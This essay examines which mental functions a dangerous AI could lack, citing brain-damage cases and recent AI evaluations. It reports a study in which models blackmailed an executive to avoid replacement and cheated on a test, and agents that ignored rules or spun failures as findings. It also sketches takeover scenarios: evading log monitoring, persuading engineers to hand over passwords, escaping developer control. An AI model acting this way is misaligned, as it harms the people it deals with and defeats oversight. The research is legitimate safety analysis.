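S.M. has intelligence in the normal range and has brought up three children. She knows what a threat is, so understanding danger does not require feeling afraid of it. But her history suggests that fear helps people avoid danger, since most people would have found another route home. She can still feel some fear, because she panicked when researchers had her breathe air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide. She also remembers a large dog frightening her as a child, so she may have learned something from fear before the disease had done its damage.

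In 2010 Benedetto De Martino and colleagues offered S.M. and another patient with similar damage a series of gambles. Most people refuse an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15, because losses weigh on them more than equal gains do. The two patients did not show this reluctance, although they still responded normally to how much a gamble was worth on average. Judged by expected value, losing fear made them more rational about small bets. The same loss could ruin someone who bets everything at once, unless that person has another way to track the danger.

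The tissue that people associate with emotion serves other functions as well, so none of these cases shows that a developer could simply remove "the emotional part" of the brain. A man known as Roger lost his amygdalae and much of the surrounding tissue to an infection at 28. His IQ is still about average and his family says he is always happy, but he can't form new memories of events.

### Any agent with several goals

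In 1967, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, made an argument that does not depend on evidence from patients. He was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that computer programs pursue one goal at a time and without emotion, while people have many motives at once. Simon asked what a system with many motives would need.

Such a system can attend to only a few things at a time, so it works on its goals more or less in turn. It needs rules for when to stop working on a goal, such as when the result is good enough, when time runs out or when it has failed too often. Because the world changes while it works, it also needs a mechanism that detects urgent events and can interrupt whatever it is doing. An animal, for example, has to notice an approaching predator and stop eating. Simon argued that emotion serves this function in people.

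The argument is convincing, but computers already have most of what it requires. An ordinary computer has *interrupts*, signals that make the processor drop one task and attend to another, and nobody supposes that it feels alarmed. The hard part is judging which events deserve an interruption. A system that had broken into a bank's network would have to notice that somebody had started to read the access logs, while ignoring many harmless events that look similar.

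Unlike a person, a machine could also avoid some of the problem by running many copies of itself, with one monitoring the logs while the others worked. But the copies might still need the same money or computers, and the machine would then need a way to decide which copy got them.

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), another founder of AI, went further than Simon. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) and *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he argued that emotions are ways of thinking, and that each one switches some mental resources on and others off. Anger, for example, makes people quicker and more determined but less careful. Minsky describes a scientist who is getting sleepy over a problem and imagines that a rival is about to solve it. The anger keeps him working.

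On this view, a machine without emotions would be stuck with a single way of thinking. But even if a mind needs several ways of thinking, they need not be the human ones. The sleepy scientist used anger to overcome tiredness and boredom, and a machine that doesn't get tired or bored wouldn't need anger for that.

### Learning and steering

Simon takes the goals for granted in his argument. Steven Byrnes has a theory of where they come from. He divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, the amygdalae and the cerebellum. It starts with almost no knowledge and learns during life. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits specified by the genes. Among other things, it sends rewards to the learning subsystem.

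In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel and a human have fairly similar learning machinery but learn very different things, because the steering subsystem rewards burying nuts in the squirrel and gaining status in the human.

He then considers which parts of the steering subsystem a generally intelligent machine would need. He thinks a machine that learns like a brain would need some curiosity, and perhaps something that draws its attention to people and language. Otherwise it might spend forever finding patterns in clouds. It would not need hunger, disgust, love or guilt, and its developers could instead give it drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

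Even curiosity may be necessary only during development. A trained system whose goal is to invent a better solar cell will look for new information because it has learned that information helps, whether or not it enjoys learning. Early in training it hasn't learned this yet, so something else has to make it explore.

Byrnes argues that general intelligence does not require the usual social drives. His evidence includes S.M., autistic people, and two or three "high-functioning sociopaths" he has known, who could make and carry out elaborate plans. Acquaintances are weak evidence, and he thinks such people still have some social drives, since they find people more interesting to manipulate than toys. His cases show that social drives can differ greatly from the usual ones, but not that a person could develop normally with none.

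Language models do not fit his picture well, as he says. They first learn by predicting text written by people. Those people were curious and had already decided what was worth writing about, so they did much of the exploring that the model would otherwise have to do.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Text written by people is also full of emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for traces of it inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each about a character who feels that emotion. They recorded the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes, while it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged these numbers, subtracted the average across all the emotions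 and filtered out patterns that also appear in neutral text. This gave them an *emotion vector*, a pattern of activity that goes with that emotion.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was dangerous than if it was safe, though the messages were otherwise nearly identical.

The researchers then strengthened or weakened individual vectors and observed how the model behaved. In one test, it played an office assistant that learns from company emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it had to write a program that adds up lists of numbers faster than any legitimate method allows. It could pass by cheating, because the test lists happened to follow a simple pattern that let a formula calculate the total.

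| Change to the model | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" strengthened | 72% | 100% |
| "Calm" weakened | 66% | 100% |
| "Desperate" weakened or "calm" strengthened | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail test used an earlier version of the model because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested. In the programming example with "desperate" strengthened, the model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate, so someone reading only its text would have missed the cause.

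Slightly strengthening the anger pattern increased blackmail, but strengthening it a lot made the model tell the whole company about the affair and so lose its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also increased blackmail and left the model with few moral reservations. So these patterns can help or spoil a strategy, much as the corresponding emotions do in people.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the patterns do not imply that the model feels anything. They also found no lasting mood. The vectors track the emotion most relevant to the text at that point, and the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in a story.

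The model may only have been writing what a desperate character would write, but the executive would still receive the same email. A more serious limitation is that the researchers adjusted the vectors artificially, so the experiments show that these patterns can change what the model does, but not how often they cause bad behaviour in ordinary use.

The result also means that a developer who wants a language model without functional emotions may have to remove them on purpose. Nobody set out to give the model these patterns. It probably acquired them because tracking how people feel makes it easier to predict what they will write. Similarly, the version of AlexNet that Xu and colleagues trained on images without faces could still tell faces apart.

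### Whether feeling makes a difference

Felt experience is the one part of emotion for which there is no agreed test, in machines or even in other people. A forecaster can mostly do without a test, because a lack of feeling would not limit what a machine can do under either of two assumptions. If feeling afraid adds nothing to what the brain's fear circuits do, a machine could omit the feeling and behave in the same way. If instead any system with the right circuits feels afraid as a result, a machine that needs those circuits will have the feeling too, whether or not its developers intended it.

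A dangerous general AI would need feelings only if they contribute something that no unfeeling mechanism can replace. The evidence for that is thin. In a 2005 experiment, Piotr Winkielman and colleagues showed thirsty people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Those who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of a sweet drink, though they reported no change in how they felt. An emotional reaction can therefore affect what people do, at least in small matters, without a feeling that they can report. Whether a machine feels anything would matter a great deal to how people should treat it, but that is a separate question from what it can do.

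### Understanding without sharing

To gain power through people, a system has to predict what will frighten, flatter or reassure them. It doesn't need to feel fear to know that a threat will frighten someone. Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, which is understanding what another person feels, from *affective empathy*, which is sharing it. The standard human example of understanding feelings without sharing them is *psychopathy*, a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, little guilt and a readiness to manipulate others.

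In 2010 Alice Jones and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies, autistic boys and others. The boys with psychopathic tendencies said they cared less about victims of aggression, but had no particular trouble working out what other people were thinking. The autistic boys had trouble working out what others were thinking, but did not report caring less about victims. This is close to a double dissociation, though the groups' abilities differed by degree.

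The separation is less clear in adults. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of one hand caressing, hitting or rejecting another. The offenders showed less activity than other men in brain areas that are also active when people have such experiences themselves. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked both groups to try to feel what the people in the films felt. Lindsey Drayton and colleagues (2018) similarly found that offenders with psychopathy could take another person's point of view when the task required it, but did so less automatically.

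Some people with psychopathy may understand others well mainly when they have a reason to try. A human manipulator could miss things by not paying attention, but an AI system that closely reads every message from its target may not have that weakness.

People who score high on psychopathy can be persuasive when it matters. In a 2009 study of 310 Canadian prisoners, Stephen Porter and colleagues found that high scorers were about two and a half times as likely as the others to win early release, even though they were more likely to reoffend. They apparently persuaded the parole board, or at least avoided saying anything that hurt their case.

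Language models also do well on tests of understanding people. Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, with tasks such as choosing the best way to calm an angry colleague. The models averaged 81 per cent, against 56 per cent for people. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 matched adults at following chains of belief, such as what one person thinks another person wants a third to believe. Choosing an answer from a list is easier than working out what somebody feels or wants in a negotiation, so these scores probably overstate the models' ability. But they are strong evidence against the idea that a machine must have a human emotional life to understand one.

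### Persuasion by AI

Several experiments have measured whether AI can change people's minds. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as they did.

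In much larger experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring the conversation to the individual made the models only slightly more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it how to argue raised it by up to 27 per cent. The most effective approach was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, but the more persuasive models also made more false claims.

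These models persuaded people largely by making more claims than their opponents could check, which takes knowledge and fluency more than emotional insight. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had found something similar when GPT-4 talked to people who believed in conspiracy theories. It responded to the specific evidence each person gave. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later.

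A dangerous system would have to persuade people to act, not just to change their answers on a questionnaire. It might need an engineer to hand over a password, which could get him fired, or a general to ignore an order. People resist such requests much harder, and their colleagues can warn them. But a system that can write to a million people needs only a few to agree, and it can keep talking to those few for months.

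### More dangerous, or worse at cooperation?

Guilt and sympathy stop most people from doing many harmful things that would benefit them. Byrnes argues that a system without such drives would behave ethically only when doing so served another goal, such as winning allies. It could still pass an ethics exam, as Elliot did.

Social emotions also cause harm. People kill out of jealousy, revenge and loyalty to cruel leaders. A machine without those emotions would lack those motives, but it could still have practical reasons to hurt people. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* predicts that advanced AI will be indifferent to humans and may kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else.

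The best argument that a dangerous AI would need social emotions draws on the economist Robert Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Suppose two people want to open a restaurant, and either could steal from the till undetected. Each would like a partner who would feel too guilty to steal, so someone who visibly has a conscience will get opportunities that a purely calculating person will not. Anger can also help, because people hesitate to cheat someone who will take revenge even when it harms their own interests. If Frank is right, an AI without social emotions would have trouble finding the partners it would usually need to take power.

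Some evidence for this comes from Paul Babiak and colleagues (2010), who assessed 203 managers and executives. Those who scored higher on psychopathy got better ratings for communication and strategic thinking, but worse ratings for teamwork and overall performance. Psychopathy also tends to involve impulsiveness, however, which could explain the bad ratings even if a lack of guilt played no part. A patient machine with no conscience would not steal from the till as long as the restaurant was worth more to it than the money.

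A system without social emotions could still win trust by signing contracts, leaving money with a third party or building a record of keeping its promises. It could also imitate a conscience, and people dealing with it through a screen would have few ways to tell. The system therefore seems likely to lose some cooperation, mostly from people who know it lacks these emotions, but it would also be free of a restraint that would otherwise apply to all its dealings. On balance, that makes a capable system more dangerous. Its partners could rely on it only while it expected to gain from them, and a system close to taking power would soon have no such reason to keep its word.

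## Language, memory, planning and learning

To get things done through people, a machine has to talk to them, remember what it promised, plan the work and learn what it doesn't know about the job. A mind makes up for other missing functions mostly through language, memory, planning and learning, so these four should be harder to leave out. The evidence comes from people who have lost one of these functions, the substitutes they use, and AI systems that lack the same function.

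### Thought without language

*Aphasia* is a loss of language caused by brain damage, usually from a stroke on the left side of the brain. People with severe aphasia can't produce or understand sentences. If thinking were silent talking, they would also lose most of their ability to reason.

In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men who had lost most of their grammar after large injuries to the left hemisphere. The men had some trouble with number words, but they could still add, subtract, multiply and divide, and they could handle brackets. To see that 5 × (6 + 2) is 40 while (5 × 6) + 2 is 32, you have to work out which parts belong together, as you do with a long sentence. The men could do this with numbers but not with words. In 2000, Varley and Siegal had described a man with severe aphasia who could work out what someone with a mistaken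 belief would do next.

*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports on two more people, S.A. and P.R. Neither could name any pictures aloud, and P.R. could write the names of only 2 out of 60. Yet both did nearly as well as healthy people of their age at judging whether the event in a drawing was plausible. In healthy people, the language areas become active during the same task, but the effects of brain damage are better evidence than a scan of whether a person needs a region for a task.

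Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that there is a double dissociation between language and reasoning. Some people with aphasia reason well, while some people with certain genetic disorders speak fluently but reason poorly.

Not all the evidence fits. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* describes patients who took a card-sorting test in which they had to discover the rules. Seventy per cent of them worked out at least two of the six rules, but none of these had a severe loss of comprehension. Many patients who had lost mainly grammar did well. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* also reports a strong relationship between language and exact calculation after brain damage,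 apparently wherever the damage was.

These findings don't contradict Varley's results from three men, because one person who can calculate without grammar is enough to show that it is possible. But S.A. and P.R. still understood many single words. There is good evidence that an adult can think without grammar or speech, but much weaker evidence that an adult can do so without knowing what words mean.

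All these people also had language for decades before they lost it. *The Psychologist* makes this point about Varley's patients, who may have needed language to learn mathematics. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, goes further and argues that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves.

The best evidence about development comes from deaf people who grew up in hearing families and never learned a sign language. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four such adults in Nicaragua, who communicated with gestures they had invented. They had jobs, handled money and got on with their neighbours. But when the researchers showed them a row of more than three objects and asked them to lay out the same number, they were often slightly off. A person can therefore develop a good deal of practical intelligence without a conventional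 language, but probably not exact arithmetic.

GPT models developed fluent language before much of their reasoning ability. GPT-4 wrote fluent prose but failed the on-the-spot reasoning questions in Hendrycks and colleagues' examination, while GPT-5 got most of them right.

Current models also seem to depend on language for thinking more than people do. Many solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with and without these steps in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Without them, it skimmed the scientific literature and wrote much worse papers. So such a machine may need language to reason, even though S.A. and P.R. could reason with very little.

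Programs without language have mastered narrow subjects. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, but it can't take instructions for other tasks or ask people for help. An AI that relied on people to carry out its plans would have serious difficulty without language, because it could convey only a limited amount in pictures.

### Living without new memories

In 1953 a surgeon operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy, and removed most of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, from both sides of his brain. Scientists called him H.M. until his death in 2008. The operation reduced his seizures but left him almost unable to form lasting memories of facts or events. He reread the same magazines without finding them familiar, and he had to be reintroduced to his doctors at each visit.

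Two years after the operation, his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before. He could talk sensibly, follow a joke and hold a number in mind as long as nothing distracted him. He could also learn some skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he got better over three days although he didn't remember having done it before.

H.M. could still reason about whatever was in front of him, but he couldn't manage his own life. He lived with his parents, then with a relative, and then in a nursing home. Nobody with his condition could build a business or a conspiracy over several years, because they would forget who was involved.

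Like people with aphasia, H.M. had learned most of what he knew before his impairment. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged, one at birth, one at four and one at nine. They couldn't give a reliable account of their day, and their parents couldn't leave them alone. But all three went to ordinary schools, learned to read and picked up a roughly normal stock of facts. People can apparently learn facts without being able to remember events. The three could still retain some of what they learned, though, and a child who retained nothing would never learn to talk.

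People with bad memories often rely on notes, but notes work only if the person reads them at the right moment and believes them. The musician Clive Wearing, who lost his memory to an infection in 1985, kept a diary in which he wrote again and again that he was now awake for the first time. He crossed out the earlier entries because he didn't believe he had been awake when he wrote them.

### Whether notes are enough for a machine

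Most language models stop learning when their developers finish training them, because using a model doesn't change the numbers stored inside it. After that, a model can use a new fact only while the fact is in its *context*, the text it is currently working from. This resembles H.M.'s condition, but a model's context can hold several books, whereas H.M. lost track of what he was doing when somebody interrupted him. H.M. also got better at tracing the star with practice, but practice alone doesn't change a model.

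Developers therefore give models files for notes and ways to search them. These notes are meant to replace *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience without losing what one already knows. Whether they are good enough became one of the main disputes in AI in 2025.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning would delay AI's replacement of human workers by years. He imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners who each get one try. When one makes a mistake, the teacher sends him away and writes instructions for the next. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not turn out to be a barrier. He argued that models learn a great deal in training and can already hold days' worth of human reading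 in context.

A model that keeps changing its stored numbers as it learns can lose what it learned before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned to add two, it forgot how to add one. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a language model. After ordinary training on new facts, its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 89 per cent. When they changed only the small part of the model most specific to the new facts, it learned just as many of them and the score fell by 11 per cent. A system that lost that much each time it learned something would still soon become unable to do its job.

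Results with notes are mixed. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which three leading models played a complex board game 30 times and didn't improve, even though they could write down what they had learned. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty, but that improvement came from developers training new models.

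Results on paid work are similar. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real projects that companies had paid freelancers to do, such as architectural drawings and animations. At first, the best system completed only 2.5 per cent of them to a standard that a client would accept. The Lowdown Blog (2026) blamed many of the failures on the models' lack of long-term memory and poor vision. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which ran the newer models with better supporting software. Claude Fable 5 still failed most of the projects, but the sixfold rise suggests that much of the original gap had causes other than a lack of memory.

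Notes seem to be a fair substitute for remembering facts, such as a password or a promise, but a poor one for learning a skill. Developers can add the skill by retraining the system, but a system that had escaped their control would have to retrain itself or make do with the skills it had.

### Planning and checking one's own work

Some people with damage to the front of the brain have a high IQ but can't manage a trip to the shops. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess sent three such patients to a shopping street with a list of small jobs, such as buying a brown loaf, finding out the price of a pound of tomatoes and being at a certain place fifteen minutes after they started. They also had to follow rules, such as not entering a shop except to buy something. The patients understood the jobs and the rules, but they left more jobs undone and broke more rules than healthy people did.

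John Duncan has identified a set of areas in the frontal and parietal lobes that become active in almost any difficult task, whether it involves words, numbers or shapes. He calls these areas the *multiple-demand network*. In 2018 he, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues compared patients' brain injuries with their scores on tests of reasoning about new problems. Patients with more damage to this network had lost more of that ability, but damage to the language areas was not linked to such a loss.

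*The language network is not engaged in object categorization* similarly found that sorting objects activates the multiple-demand network and has little effect on the language areas. Some people with severe word-finding difficulty were bad at sorting by a single feature such as colour, and the study suggests that they also had damage to areas that control attention and effort. The same explanation may hold for the aphasic patients who failed to discover the card-sorting rules, because a large stroke can damage both networks.

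A network that takes part in nearly every hard task is a bad candidate for removal. People also don't seem to grow a replacement for damaged frontal tissue. Anderson and colleagues studied two adults who had frontal injuries as babies, and neither made realistic plans.

External aids can partly substitute for memory. In a trial that Barbara Wilson and colleagues published in 2001, people with memory and planning problems, most of them after a brain injury, carried a pager that reminded them what to do and when. Most of them completed more of their daily tasks with it. The pager replaced remembering a plan, but other people still had to do the planning by choosing the tasks and writing the messages.

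### Six days to write a paper

Kirgis and colleagues tested planning in AI by giving an agent (a model that can use tools and work unattended) two entire research projects. The questions came from two teams of scientists who had finished papers but not yet published them, so the answers were not on the internet. One question was about the characters that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when data in a table has changed so much that a model's predictions from it are no longer reliable. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days to answer each question and write its own paper. For each project, it had $3,000 to spend on the model, plus rented processors for experiments.

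It did all the engineering by itself, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had answered a survey question beforehand expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. But the original authors graded its two papers as they would submissions to a leading conference and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

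Kirgis and colleagues read the agent's records to find out what had gone wrong. The agent's initial ideas were good and resembled those the scientists had started with. But it tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. In one project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, it had rejected all six of its approaches after 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. Instead of starting again, it wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. One grader called this a kind of "proof by example" fallacy.

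It also stopped after spending less than half its budget, ignored rules it had acknowledged at the start, and went over the page limit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that model spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

The agent could have a copy of itself review each draft. In fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human graders found later. The agent responded by adding qualifications. It seems to have been better at noticing faults than at changing course because of them, a little like Elliot, who could describe the right choice and then fail to make it. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

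The study is small, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But bias would not easily explain the problems with the page limit or the unspent money.

### An ordinary week at Epoch AI

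Epoch AI tested models on less ambitious work, much of it the kind its own staff do every week. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the staff gave six models eleven tasks, including designing a graphic, analysing data and planning a research project. They marked the results against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. A model had to score 100 per cent before Epoch would hand the task over to it. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

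The models tended to succeed at the easier items, so a score of 65 doesn't mean that they were 65 per cent of the way to full competence. They could suggest a promising line of research but had trouble turning it into an experiment that somebody could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to copy when it was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, but it crammed too much into the graphic.

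A month later the models had improved, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, still found that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two are about equal on Epoch's general index of capability. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor would at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own work to better work by people.

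Hong's findings resemble those of Kirgis and colleagues, who used different models, tasks and graders. In both studies the models were good at work with a clear target and bad at judging whether a result was good enough or whether to start again. This agreement makes it less likely that either result came from a quirk of the method.

These limits may not hold for long. Epoch had to drop a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also getting harder to measure. Fable 5.2 is newer than any model Kirgis and colleagues tested. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, had it do original academic research, which Mowshowitz (2026) calls interesting and useful in *Fable 5.2 is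 the New Bazooka*. This is one project chosen by one enthusiast, but it shows that the failures of the summer were not a fixed limit.

A person can also do the planning for a model that plans badly. Epoch's staff check the output and decide what to do next, and a criminal could do the same for a model that helps him. A system acting for itself against opposition has nobody to do this, so planning is the function it needs most, and strategic competence requires planning by definition.

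### A core of intelligence, or a great many skills

Steven Byrnes thinks the ability that matters most is working out what to do when something new upsets a plan. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that people can take on a task nobody has prepared them for and "just figure it out". For example, a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours, without anyone first having to carry out a research project or breed humans suited to the task.

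He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning method that nobody has yet discovered and that language models lack. His argument rests on the brain:

1. The instructions for building a brain fit into the human genome, which is fairly small, so the design can't be very complicated.
2. There was little time for evolution to change it after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.
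3. Yet this one design, without further changes, has produced farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.
4. So a single, fairly simple design can be enough for all of them, and developers could find it.

His test for general intelligence is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and bring its revenue to a billion dollars a year with no human help. He writes that if people were like current AI, they could do bits of this but would need angels to step in repeatedly and keep the project on track. Kirgis and colleagues' agent fits that description well, because it repaired its machines but could not keep the research on track.

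Byrnes argues that the core could still be undiscovered, even with so much money at stake. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare when there is a lot of profit to be made. But he says that a simple idea can take a long time to find, as wheels on suitcases did, and that the human cortex shows there is still something important to discover about learning.

The rival view is that general ability consists of a great many skills. Minsky wrote in *The Society of Mind* that the trick that makes people intelligent "is that there is no trick". The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2008 that minds, like economies, improve mostly through many small additions.

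The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) has the best examples for this side because they describe people who failed to figure out how to survive. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died beside a creek in the Australian desert, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had been eating nardoo, a local fern, without knowing how to prepare it so that it would nourish them. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha fed him. Burke and Wills had the same brain design as the Yandruwandha but lacked their thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. People did work out how to prepare nardoo at some point, as Byrnes could answer, but it may have taken many people and several generations, which is a weaker ability than one person figuring it out in an afternoon.

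Both sides think an adult mind has thousands of skills, but they disagree about what developers have to provide to build such a mind. On Byrnes's view, the core learns all of these skills. If that is right, developers might need to provide only the learning method, a few drives, some way of sensing and affecting a world, and time. No number of other functions would make up for a missing core. With the core, the finished system would pick up skills like face recognition or bookkeeping when it needed them. Leaving out such functions would save little, and Byrnes guesses that dropping irrelevant ones like smell would reduce the resources a brain-like system needs by only a factor of about two.

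If the rival view is right, no small set of skills is sufficient for general intelligence, and each missing skill limits what a system can do. Suppose every job needs thirty skills, drawn at random from a very large number. A system with 90 per cent of all skills could do about 4 per cent of jobs, and one with 99 per cent could do about 74 per cent. Real jobs have looser requirements, because one skill can often stand in for another. But a system might still seem nearly complete while failing at most long projects, and might then improve quickly as it gained the last few skills.

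Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who suggested in 2018 that a mind only as smart as a crow might beat people at science if it were designed for science. Christiano pointed out that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any person at chess. On this view, a particular kind of harm might need very few skills.

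Recent tests provide some evidence against Byrnes's view. ARC-AGI-3 tests figuring things out on a small scale. It is a set of small video games without instructions, so a player has to find out the rules and the aim by trying things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 99.9 per cent. According to the software company MindStudio, the model kept its reasoning from one step to the next during the test, which gave it a memory that earlier models had lacked. The team that runs ARC-AGI-3 considers the result a real advance in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

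A language model can learn an unfamiliar game, at least a short one. Nobody has shown a model doing the same over months in a messy field, as Byrnes's company would require. Each new model does more of what the last one couldn't, so models seem to be gradually gaining skills rather than lacking a single crucial function. But humans still learn far more from far less experience than any of these models, and if somebody finds out how, a much smaller set of functions may be enough for a dangerous AI.

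### Which functions a system could lack

In the table, a function is *omissible* if a system doesn't need its result, *replaceable* if the system needs the result but can get it another way, and *so far required* if no known system has general intelligence or strategic competence without the function. The marks describe what a system needs in order to perform. During its development, a system may still need an omissible function, or text by people who had it.

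| Function | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Omissible | Face-blind people qualify as doctors and win elections. |
| Sight | Omissible | People blind from birth have general intelligence. Some physical work needs a substitute. |
| Fine motor control | Replaceable | Madeleine became well read without using her hands. A machine can hire people or, increasingly, use robots. |
| Feeling fear | Omissible | S.M. understands danger without feeling much fear, but she needs another way to avoid it. |
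| Guilt and sympathy | Omissible | Some people with psychopathy plan and persuade well. They lose some cooperation. |
| Acting on estimates of value | So far required | Elliot knew what to do and didn't do it. Chess programs have a simple version. |
| Understanding other people | So far required for working through people | Language models do well on tests of it without any proof that they feel anything. |
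| Language for thinking | Omissible in adults | Varley's patients calculated without grammar. Current language models seem to need it more. |
| Language for dealing with people | So far required | AlphaZero can't ask for help or give orders. |
| Lasting memory after training | Replaceable in part | H.M. reasoned well but could not live alone. Notes can hold facts, but they are a poor way to gain skills. |
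| Planning and self-monitoring | So far required | Shallice and Burgess's patients failed at errands. Kirgis and colleagues and Hong found similar failures in AI. |
| Learning something new | So far required | Both sides of the dispute over a core accept that a general mind must cope with new tasks. AI can do so in short games. |

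## Which abilities would make a system dangerous

General intelligence and strategic competence both seem to require planning and learning, but causing a disaster may require less. A program that could only break into computers might still cut off a city's heating in winter, even without general knowledge of the world. So how many functions a dangerous system could lack depends on how much harm counts as dangerous.

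### Ruling the world, or killing ten million people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a demanding standard in *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book about AI far more intelligent than people. He defines an AI as having a *decisive strategic advantage* if its technology and other advantages would let it achieve "complete world domination". An AI that destroyed civilisation and itself in the same attack would not meet this definition, because it would not have gained control of the world.

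To cover such cases, Kaj Sotala proposed a lower threshold in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019). An AI has a *major strategic advantage* if its advantages are "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He defines a catastrophic risk as one that might do serious damage worldwide and kill at least ten million people, about one person in 800.

An AI that wants to dominate the world has to defeat governments and then stay in power. To do that, it must notice plots against it and keep power stations and chip factories running, which no AI today could do without people. An AI that kills ten million people needs to succeed only once and doesn't have to survive, so it could be very bad at running an economy or remembering what it promised a year earlier.

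A system can also gain an advantage from its position rather than its mind. In *Some conceptual highlights*, his summary of the argument, Sotala notes that someone with ordinary human intelligence could start a third world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. A system also needs no skill at escaping if its developers let it out. Sotala suggests that they might do so for profit, for criminal purposes, on moral grounds, because they think it is safe, or because they are dying and have nothing to lose. An AI that officially only advises a company might in effect run it, if its advice had never been wrong and no manager wanted to risk his job by ignoring it.

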